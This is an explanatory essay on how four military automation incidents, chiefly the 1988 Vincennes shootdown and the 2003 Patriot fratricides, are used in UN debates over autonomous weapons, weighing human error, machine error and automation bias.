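# How military automation incidents are used in the autonomous weapons debate

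## The dispute and the four incidents

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have argued since 2014 over whether to prohibit such weapons, mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Well-documented combat use of autonomous weapons is still rare, so people on every side cite past incidents involving military automation. Four recur: a false missile alert in the Soviet Union in 1983, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by an American cruiser in 1988, the loss of two allied aircraft to American Patriot missiles in 2003, and a reported drone attack in Libya in 2020. Some people take these events as proof that machines fail lethally. Others blame the operators or the designers, and still others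 think more capable machines would have prevented the deaths.

### What governments disagree about

The governments in the CCW talks agree that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. That law requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, and to take precautions. The governments disagree about whether those duties are enough when no person picks the individual target.

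Ban advocates want a treaty that prohibits some or all autonomous weapons, usually with rules for the rest. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, proposed two additions to the draft then under discussion. The first would forbid any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second would limit the remaining weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC's concern was that other objects may be lawful targets only briefly.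 A civilian bus carrying soldiers, for example, may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes it.

The campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots (2026) also wants some systems banned, and asked governments to finish negotiating a treaty within one year. It warned that diplomats were focusing on legal compliance and losing sight of meaningful human control. Many states want attacks to meet this disputed standard of human understanding and influence.

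Many governments prefer the term "regulation", though their proposals often overlap with what ban advocates want. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, New Zealand asked for a binding treaty with two tiers, one of prohibitions and one of regulations. France described the same two-tier approach and was open to negotiating a treaty, but offered to work towards any mandate that all states could accept. Switzerland would combine legally binding parts with purely political commitments. Much of the argument among these states is about how many weapons to prohibit and whether the prohibitions should go beyond existing law.

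Russia relies on existing law. Its delegate told the same meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions, that autonomous weapons had large humanitarian advantages, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for more work on how existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. India wanted further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore objected that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states that build and operate these weapons stayed outside it.

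Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group that favours a treaty, counted the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the key opponents of negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Supporters are more numerous, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of them midway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block the rest, and the conference ended without a commitment to binding rules, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

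### The four incidents

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. No missiles were on their way, and the Soviet Union did not retaliate.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser with the computerised Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter. All 290 people on board died.

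During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based missile system for defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. The batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, against retreating enemy fighters in 2020. The panel classed the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it chose a target by itself or killed anyone.

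### Automation, autonomy and control

Automation is the use of a mechanical or electronic device to do something a person would otherwise do, whether observing, processing information, making a decision or acting on it. This is roughly the definition in *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

Autonomy is the more troublesome word. Hawley uses it only for systems that control all their operations without human guidance or any possibility of human intervention. Scharre, who had earlier helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, uses it more broadly in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He applies it to any system that performs a task on its own once someone has activated it, including a toaster or a thermostat. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about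 an air-defence battery and still disagree about whether to call it autonomous.

Patriot has two modes, which differ in what the operator has to do before the weapon fires. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes an attack and fires only if a person approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because of doubt, distraction or lack of time, the missile launches only in automatic mode.

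An operator overseeing a system in automatic mode exercises supervisory control, which means monitoring the system as it acts by itself and intervening when needed. Military writers also call this having a human "on the loop", and they use "in the loop" when a human approves each attack. In Hawley's definition, the supervisor does not control the system directly and receives information about its status through a computer. The supervisor may therefore have little to check the system against except its own display.

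Scharre connects the type of control to what he calls damage potential, the harm that a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. If a system waits for approval after each task, its operator can stop it at that point. A supervised system keeps running while its supervisor notices the problem and works out what to do. An unsupervised system keeps running until the task ends, and in Scharre's extreme case an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. He acknowledges that people are fallible too, since they also kill civilians and their own side by mistake and sometimes commit atrocities on purpose.

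Fratricide is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Both Patriot shootdowns were fratricides, but the destruction of the Iranian airliner was not, since the victims were foreign civilians.

Armed forces try to prevent fratricide partly through IFF, short for identification friend or foe. A radar station or another aircraft sends a coded radio challenge to an aircraft, and that aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply. A correct military reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply does not prove that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a faulty transponder or the wrong code. Airliners also carry transponders, but without the secret military codes.

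People in this debate often conflate a machine's capability with its authority. Capability is how well the machine senses, classifies and predicts. Authority is which decisions it may carry out without human approval. For example, an email spam filter's capability is how accurately it tells junk from real messages. The user sets its authority by choosing whether it marks suspicious messages or deletes them unread. Changing that setting doesn't affect the filter's accuracy, but it does change how much harm a mistake does.

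Weapons can combine capability and authority in any proportion. A landmine has almost no capability and complete authority, since it explodes under a soldier, a child or a cow. A very accurate targeting system may have no authority to fire at all. The claim that better machines would have prevented a tragedy is about capability, and it does not imply that those machines should have had permission to fire.

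### From the old systems to the weapons now in dispute

None of the three older systems was the kind of autonomous weapon the debate has mostly been about, one that people release to find and attack targets by itself. The Soviet warning system carried no weapons. The captain of the Vincennes authorised the launch. Patriot comes closest, and Hawley counts it among the first American tactical systems to bring "lethal autonomy" into combat, meaning lethal force with little direct human oversight. But its operators chose the mode and could abort a missile in flight.

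For years diplomats could leave such cases aside because the CCW discussions excluded existing weapons, according to an older briefing from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. That exclusion is less certain now. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the description covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of their designers' intentions or their primary function. A weapon also meets the description if people specify only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to attack.

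Read literally, this could well cover a Patriot battery, because the automatic mode exists whether or not anyone has switched it on. Whether a future treaty would reach old air defences is another matter. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), expressly left open the possible exclusion of certain types of systems. (The initials stand for the expert group's name, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems.)

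Classifying Patriot differently would not settle what its failures show about other weapons. An argument from any of the older incidents needs a premise linking what went wrong then to what the weapons now in dispute would do. Someone who cites the Patriot fratricides in favour of a ban might assume that such errors become more frequent, or harder to stop, once no person has to approve an attack. Someone who cites the Vincennes in favour of more automation has to assume that a machine with authority over the decision would have recognised the airliner and held its fire. Both premises could be true, but neither is part of the record of what happened.

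The Kargu-2 case has a different problem, which is that the event itself is unconfirmed. If the UN panel classed the drone correctly, it belongs to the disputed category, and the argument does not have to extrapolate from an older kind of system.

### Three questions for every incident

Assessing each incident starts with identifying what failed. Scharre lists malfunctions, software bugs, changed surroundings, hacking and human error among the possible causes, and several can operate at once. In his preface to Hawley's paper, he attributed the Patriot fratricides to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". Anyone who calls an incident simply a machine error or a human error has to show that the other causes contributed little.

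What would have prevented an incident is a separate and harder question, because the answer describes something that did not happen. A mistake by a machine or its operator does not show that the other would have done better. Scharre says that to keep effective control of an autonomous system, people must be able to predict how it will behave in the setting where they use it, including the conditions in which it will fail, and correct it when it does. These requirements are a fair test of a proposed remedy. For example, a rule requiring human approval helps only if the person approving has the time and information to refuse.

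Hawley complains that enthusiasts for newer automation dismiss experience like his, thinking "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply." He grants that the technology is improving but thinks the older lessons still apply, especially those about the tasks left to the human operator, which are difficult to train for and perform. That is a reason to take the old cases seriously when a new system leaves its operators in a similar position. The old cases are a weaker guide to weapons with no operator to supervise them, or to software that works on different principles. Four well-known cases also cannot establish how often such failures occur. That would require knowing how many times similar systems worked as intended, and how often people without them make the same kind of error.

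## Vincennes: machine error or human error?

People have given opposite accounts of what failed aboard the USS Vincennes. When some of the Navy's findings leaked in the summer of 1988, Time magazine reported that blame had fallen on the men operating the cruiser's equipment, not on the equipment itself. In *In the Loop?* (2009), the defence analyst P. W. Singer gave nearly the reverse account, in which the crew had good evidence that the aircraft was an airliner but trusted the computer instead.

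Most of what is known about the shootdown comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team had unusually good evidence because the cruiser's Aegis system had recorded its radar tracks, the transponder replies it received and most of the buttons its operators pressed. The team found that these recordings conflicted with the crew's testimony.

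### Seven minutes

The shootdown happened during a gunfight. On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, headed for the boats at high speed and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Airlines shared the airport with the Iranian military, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters there. American commanders had also warned their ships to expect trouble around the 4 July holiday.

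The Vincennes's radar picked up the airliner almost immediately after it took off at 10:17, at a distance of 47 nautical miles and an altitude of 900 feet. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's delay.

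Aegis gives every aircraft a track number, and the airliner's was 4474. In minute 1 another frigate, the USS Sides, reported the same aircraft over the ships' shared data link as 4131. The Vincennes's computers matched the two tracks and replaced 4474 with 4131. Three minutes later a British warship, HMS Manchester, used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

The Vincennes's crew misidentified the airliner as an F-14 in minute 3. The airliner's transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. But the ship's identification supervisor announced that he had also seen code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode that the Airbus was not equipped to send. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

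Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had matched an IFF reply from another source to the airliner. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his console as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection moved with the aircraft, but the area where his IFF indicator picked up replies stayed around Bandar Abbas, because an operator had to move it by hand. A military aircraft parked at the airport could have sent the code, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship.

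In the same minute, one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the control room.

In minute 4 the officer coordinating air defence radioed the regional task force commander that the ship would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around then, another officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing. He jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him.

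The crew broadcast warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies, some addressed to an "Iranian F-14", and nobody answered. Fogarty thought the airline pilot, busy with the climb and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. When the aircraft passed the 20-mile mark in minute 5, Rogers held his fire because the ship had picked up no electronic emissions to confirm that the aircraft was a fighter.

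Near the end of minute 6, with the aircraft about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. The air-defence officer passed this to Rogers without checking the altitude on his own console. Rogers turned the firing key at 7 minutes 5 seconds, about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet and 8 miles from the ship, killing all 290 people aboard.

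### What Aegis displayed

The tapes contradict several things that the crew believed at the moment of firing.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, above 12,000 feet at the decision to fire | Descending; 7,800 feet in the ship's report that evening |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing; 445 knots in the evening report |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 only | Also Mode II, code 1100 |
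| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor, about 3 miles from its centre | Turning into an attack position |

Of these, the altitude was the strongest evidence against an attack. The speed was weak evidence, since Iranian F-14s on patrol also flew at 350 to 400 knots.

The correct altitude was available in the control room. An operator who selected the aircraft could read its altitude as a number on his console. The ship's radio warnings gave the altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. While Rogers was deciding to fire, Aegis was sending the correct altitude to other ships over the data link. But the four large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers could not show altitude. They showed a map with symbols, courses and speeds, and Rogers was using his screen mainly to follow the gunboats.

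Human operators entered both labels that made the airliner look dangerous. One entered "assumed enemy" under a standing order that applied to every aircraft coming from Iran. Another typed the "F-14" tag onto the large screen after the identification supervisor's announcement. Aegis had an automatic rule for labelling aircraft as assumed enemies, but it applied only to those flying at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed.

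It is still unclear why the petty officer reported a descent. Fogarty suggested that he had mixed up range and altitude on his readout, or had called out only the falling range, which others took for altitude. Navy medical experts proposed "scenario fulfilment", meaning that he was already sure he was watching an attack and unconsciously misread the data to fit. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, though perhaps not independently. The figure of 7,800 feet probably came from the moments after the missiles struck, when the wreck fell through that height.

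Investigators could not recover from the tapes what Rogers, the air-defence officer beside him and the ship's tactical action officer did at their own consoles. As a result, nobody can say exactly which aircraft's details the three men called up.

### How much of Singer's account survives

In Singer's account, the Airbus was sending signals that identified it as civilian. The Navy had acquired Aegis to fight Soviet bombers over the open North Atlantic, and in the crowded Gulf the system displayed the plane with an icon that made it look like an F-14, and therefore an "Assumed Enemy". Aegis was in semi-automatic mode, so people had to approve the attack, but none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew was willing to challenge the computer. If this account is right, the crew showed severe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

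The evidence supports some of this. Fogarty does not say which mode Aegis was in, but the tapes fit Singer's description. One operator asked more than twenty times for a radar to guide the missiles, and the system blocked him because a colleague had not finished authorising the attack. Fogarty also agreed that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones suited the open ocean better than the Gulf.

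The central claim is weaker still. The computer did not identify the aircraft as an F-14, and the "hard data" that Singer contrasts with the computer came from the computer itself. The crew mostly trusted one another. Explaining why he had accepted the reports of a descent, the air-defence officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable. He had failed to check the machine, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. At least one officer did challenge the identification, calling out that the aircraft might be commercial.

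Singer also wrote that the Vincennes could fire without asking senior officers only because the Navy had such confidence in Aegis. The ship did ask, and the rules of engagement let any commander on the scene act in self-defence. But Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among the task force commander's reasons for agreeing, so trust in the system played some part further up the chain of command.

A weaker version of Singer's argument may still be right, because a colleague's guess may carry more weight once it appears on an official display. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the report, wrote that entering the aircraft into the system as an F-14 had made the identification "positive, authoritative". The evidence cannot show how much this mattered, because many of the crew had also heard someone say "F-14" over their headsets.

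### Human error, machine error and "as designed"

A machine error is a false output or wrong action by equipment that people are using as intended, such as a radar that gives the wrong height. A human error is a mistaken belief or action by someone who had the information and the means to get it right.

By these definitions, the reports of a descent were a human error. The Mode II code is harder to classify. The supervisor's indicator displayed a reply that was probably genuine, and he attributed it to the wrong aircraft. But his equipment kept receiving signals from one place while his selection moved to another. The "assumed enemy" label fits neither definition. The operator obeyed his order and the software displayed what he entered, so any mistake was in the order, which Crist told his command to correct.

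Fogarty wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed", and the system's defenders have a strong case about its sensors. But functioning as designed only means meeting the specification. A system can do that and still lack something its users need, or have controls that are easy to press by accident.

The verdict is also narrower than it seems, because Aegis could perform as designed without preventing the central mistake. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and redesigning the displays to help with rapid decisions. Fogarty wanted a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. These proposals suggest that both men thought the design had played some part,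 but they don't settle whether the blame should move from operators to designers.

The reviewers also disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data, which is a weaker claim than that a computer in charge would not have fired. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 identification, the aircraft would still have counted as "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have treated it the same way. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci took a similar view of the errors as a whole, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, and he and Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

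If Crowe and Carlucci were right, removing the crew's misreadings would probably not have saved the airliner. The main causes would then be the gunfight, the standing order and the few minutes Rogers had to decide. The timing of the shot is some evidence against this. Rogers already believed he was facing an F-14 when he let it pass the 20-mile mark, and he fired soon after hearing that it was descending. But the aircraft was also nearing 10 miles, where his missiles would become less effective, so the timing does not show whether the report or the range prompted him to fire. Crowe and Carlucci were also explaining why nobody should face punishment, which gave them a reason to play down the errors.

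### The frigate that held its fire

The USS Sides, the frigate that had supplied the new track number, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes. It had no Aegis system, but its crew came closer to identifying the aircraft correctly. Two men aboard recalled deciding that it was a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for this regular Iran Air service. They also recalled telling the officer in charge of the control room, who did not remember hearing it. An observer described people yelling about a commercial aircraft. The captain, David Carlson, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

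This is good evidence that the aircraft's climb was visible at the time and that a crew could read it correctly. It is also evidence against a sensor fault on the Vincennes, because both ships' equipment showed the same altitude and Mode III code.

The case of the USS Sides is much weaker evidence that its crew did better because it had less automation. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying towards it. Its commander, Carlson, held fire partly because the aircraft would pass far from his ship and because an F-14 could do little damage to a ship. Those reasons would have applied to a real F-14, so his restraint does not prove that he had recognised an airliner. Separating the effect of Aegis from that of the situation would require comparing ships under similar attack with and without the system.

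Carlson thought the difference lay in how the Vincennes behaved. In a naval magazine the following year, he wrote that the cruiser had earned the nickname "Robo Cruiser" and that "restraint was not her long suit", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. He believed the cruiser had probably provoked the battle with the gunboats, according to Stars and Stripes' *Vincennes probably sought encounter officer contends* (1989). A U.S. Naval Institute article describes a confrontation with an Iranian warship a month before the shootdown. In Carlson's telling, headquarters removed the Sides from the Vincennes's control and ordered the cruiser to back off and observe. In his memoir, Rogers portrayed himself as far more cautious. If Carlson was right, the decision to seek a fight near a busy air route was an important human error, made before anyone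 saw the airliner.

### Doubts about the investigation

Fogarty was a senior officer at Central Command, which was responsible for American forces in the Gulf, so the command was partly investigating its own operation. He also had no access to the airliner's flight recorder or other evidence held by Iran. Still, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted, his findings contradicted three claims Crowe had first made to the public: that the plane was diving, that it was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, and that it was outside its normal corridor.

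The Pentagon was less open about where the cruiser had been. American officials said in 1988 that it was in international waters when it fired on the airliner. The fuller text of the Fogarty report includes a one-sentence finding that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. A shorter text, apparently the one the Pentagon released in 1988, has a blank in place of that sentence. The Pentagon acknowledged the point in 1992, after Newsweek and ABC News had raised questions, and Senator Sam Nunn called for an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Time's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that Crowe angrily denied approving a cover-up. The omission weakens the official claim that Iran alone had created the danger, though it does not cast doubt on the radar tapes.

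Another objection is technical and concerns the changed track number. In her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) reanalysed the investigation's data and interviewed Rogers. She concluded that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought, and that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart. Her analysis supported Rogers's explanation, which involved the track numbers and a second aircraft.

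Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131. But anyone who still thought of the airliner as 4474 could have called up the distant strike aircraft by mistake. The tapes show that one operator did select 4474 for five seconds in minute 5. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew wrongly reported for the airliner. The similarity may be a coincidence, and the strike aircraft's altitude of 11,900 feet does not match the 7,800 feet the crew reported.

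If Dotterway is right, the fatal confusion began when the computers correctly merged two tracks and a person kept using the old track number. At least one operator noticed the change. Rogers's console is among those with no surviving data, so it is impossible to check whether he noticed it too.

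## The Patriot fratricides: when human approval adds little

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began with an equipment error, unlike the Vincennes shootdown, in which the crew misread correct data on their displays. The Patriot's computers reported enemy missiles that did not exist, and the soldiers in charge did not catch the mistake before launch.

Neither crew thought it was shooting at an aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers that reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, the batteries were there to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles and had no air-defence role. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Patriot software classified the Tornado as one. The engagement that destroyed the F-18 began with a report of a ballistic missile.

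### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Tornado was the second of a pair flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The fullest public account of its loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force (RAF) Board of Inquiry.

The first failure was on the aircraft. The ground crew checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) before the flight and found it working, but the RAF board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a failed power supply, which might not have set off a warning in the cockpit. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the proper times, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF.

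Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Loading them might not have saved the Tornado if the power failure had disabled its whole transponder. The RAF board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

As the pilot began his descent, at about 18,000 feet, the aircraft's flight path matched the software's profile of an anti-radiation missile. The profile was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide. The RAF board thought it should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

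A symbol on the battery's display then showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the crew. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply, and had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen instantly.

A person approved this attack. Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted the classification and authorised the launch. The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode, but its account of a crew with a minute to decide fits his description.

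The operators' approval added little because they had almost nothing to check the computer against. Their one test was the IFF challenge, but the software already used the lack of a reply to help identify hostile missiles, so a broken transponder counted against the Tornado twice. Waiting would have been a better test, because the RAF board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft once its flight path changed. But the Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits may be killed if the target really is an anti-radiation missile.

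The two governments emphasised different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed their rules of engagement. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder. Most of the others concerned the American battery, including its software, rules, training and IFF procedures. The board also criticised the return route, which did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries, and the misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

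### What "autonomous" meant

One of the eight factors, "Autonomous Patriot battery operation", refers to the crew working largely alone rather than to machine autonomy. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The RAF board thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with its IFF broken.

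This is an old usage in air defence. Anti-aircraft guns were not autonomous weapons in today's sense, but Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe engagements in the era of those guns as "largely an autonomous process", because individual units did little to coordinate their fire.

Some press coverage merged the two meanings. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of the missing equipment, which is ambiguous but roughly right. A later FlightGlobal article said this mode had caused the misclassification. That is wrong, because the broad missile profile and the silent transponder caused it. The missing equipment made it harder for the crew to notice the error.

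The confusion does not affect the main arguments about Patriot, because Scharre and Hawley focus on how crews relied on the software, and their arguments don't depend on the RAF board's phrase. But a reader who sees the phrase out of context could easily conclude that the battery fired without human approval.

### The F-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired again. According to Hawley, batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

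Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was heading back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when Patriot units near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot in the rush. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

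Riggs (2004) gives a similar account in *Blue On Blue*. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the Patriot battalion before the shootdown, and he relied on unnamed sources for the events of that night. They told him the order had set off an automated launch of two missiles. The crew could have opened a screen showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked.

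News reports differ on what Central Command itself found. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the shot a human decision. However, NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reformatted news story, quotes the findings directly. According to the quoted findings, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and violated the proper procedures for doing so. This wording fits Hawley's version better, because launch status is a state of readiness.

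The accounts also disagree about what the radars had detected. In Hawley's version, electromagnetic interference produced a false track. The Patriot missile flew towards a target that was not there, switched on its seeker and found the F-18, which happened to be nearby. Central Command, however, concluded that operators at two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the F-18 itself for a missile. According to The Washington Post, each report made the other operators more confident.

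The remedy depends on the cause. Better aircraft recognition would help if the radars had misread the F-18, but it would not remove a false track with no aircraft behind it. The cause may never be known for certain. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs, and the Defense Science Board found that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

False tracks were a known problem by then. Riggs had watched them appear on Patriot displays in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report, which a researcher found on an Army website, described similar trouble at a battery in Jordan. Nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait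 about it.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. According to NBC News Clone, White's father said the missiles reached the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, which suggests there was very little time to abort. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

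### Citing the two cases together

The shootdowns support different conclusions about human approval. An operator approved the mistaken attack on the Tornado, which is good evidence that a rule requiring approval is not enough by itself to prevent such mistakes.

If Hawley is right, nobody approved the attack in the F-18 case, so the case cannot show that approval is useless. It does show that people can believe they are preventing a weapon from firing when they have already removed the last thing stopping it.

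Accounts of the F-18 case sometimes mistakenly include the approval from the Tornado case. *Incident 445*, an entry in the public AI Incident Database, describes an operator firing two missiles at the F-18 and the pilot dying "Upon Approval to Fire". Someone who relied on that entry could count two failures of human approval when there was probably only one.

A separate approval step might not have saved White, since two batteries and their headquarters all believed that a missile was coming. The best evidence that it could have helped comes from another battery about 100 miles to the south. According to Riggs's sources, that battery's display first showed the other F-18 in White's pair as an unknown aircraft, then as a ballistic missile. The officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the second F-18 survived. They had more time because they were further to the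 rear.

Having a reason to doubt the system also helped. The next day, the display at the battery that had fired at White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. These stories come from unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence than the official findings. If they are accurate, operators could overrule Patriot when they had a reason to doubt it and were willing to wait.

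### What the Defense Science Board blamed

The Defense Science Board found three broad weaknesses behind the fratricides. One was that Mode 4 IFF performed very badly. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, because the same failures had appeared in many training exercises. Another was that American air-defence systems did not share and combine their radar tracks in the way commanders tended to assume. A battery could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own battalion.

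The remaining weakness was that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel thought this would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties through the same airspace. The panel wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

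SpaceNews reported this as a finding that the Patriots had been "given too much autonomy". The paraphrase is fair about the machine's authority but leaves out much of the diagnosis. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the authority to refuse to fire. More control would have helped them little without a working transponder on the aircraft, a direct link to headquarters or training to recognise a false alarm.

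### Automation bias and vigilance

Automation bias is a common explanation for the fratricides. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which people who relied on automated decisions paid less attention to information that contradicted those decisions. Vigilance loss is a different problem, the decline in attention that sets in when someone watches for a rare event. Hawley and colleagues also cite studies in which even highly motivated operators struggled to keep watching a quiet display for more than about half an hour.

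A rested and attentive operator can still trust a machine too much, so shorter shifts might reduce vigilance loss without reducing automation bias.

The evidence for excessive trust is fairly strong. Scharre reports that an internal Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". But the term "automation bias" usually suggests an operator who overlooks contrary evidence, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little contrary evidence to overlook. Their trust probably did harm by making them less willing to wait for more evidence. They had also learned that trust from the Army, so it was hardly a personal failing.

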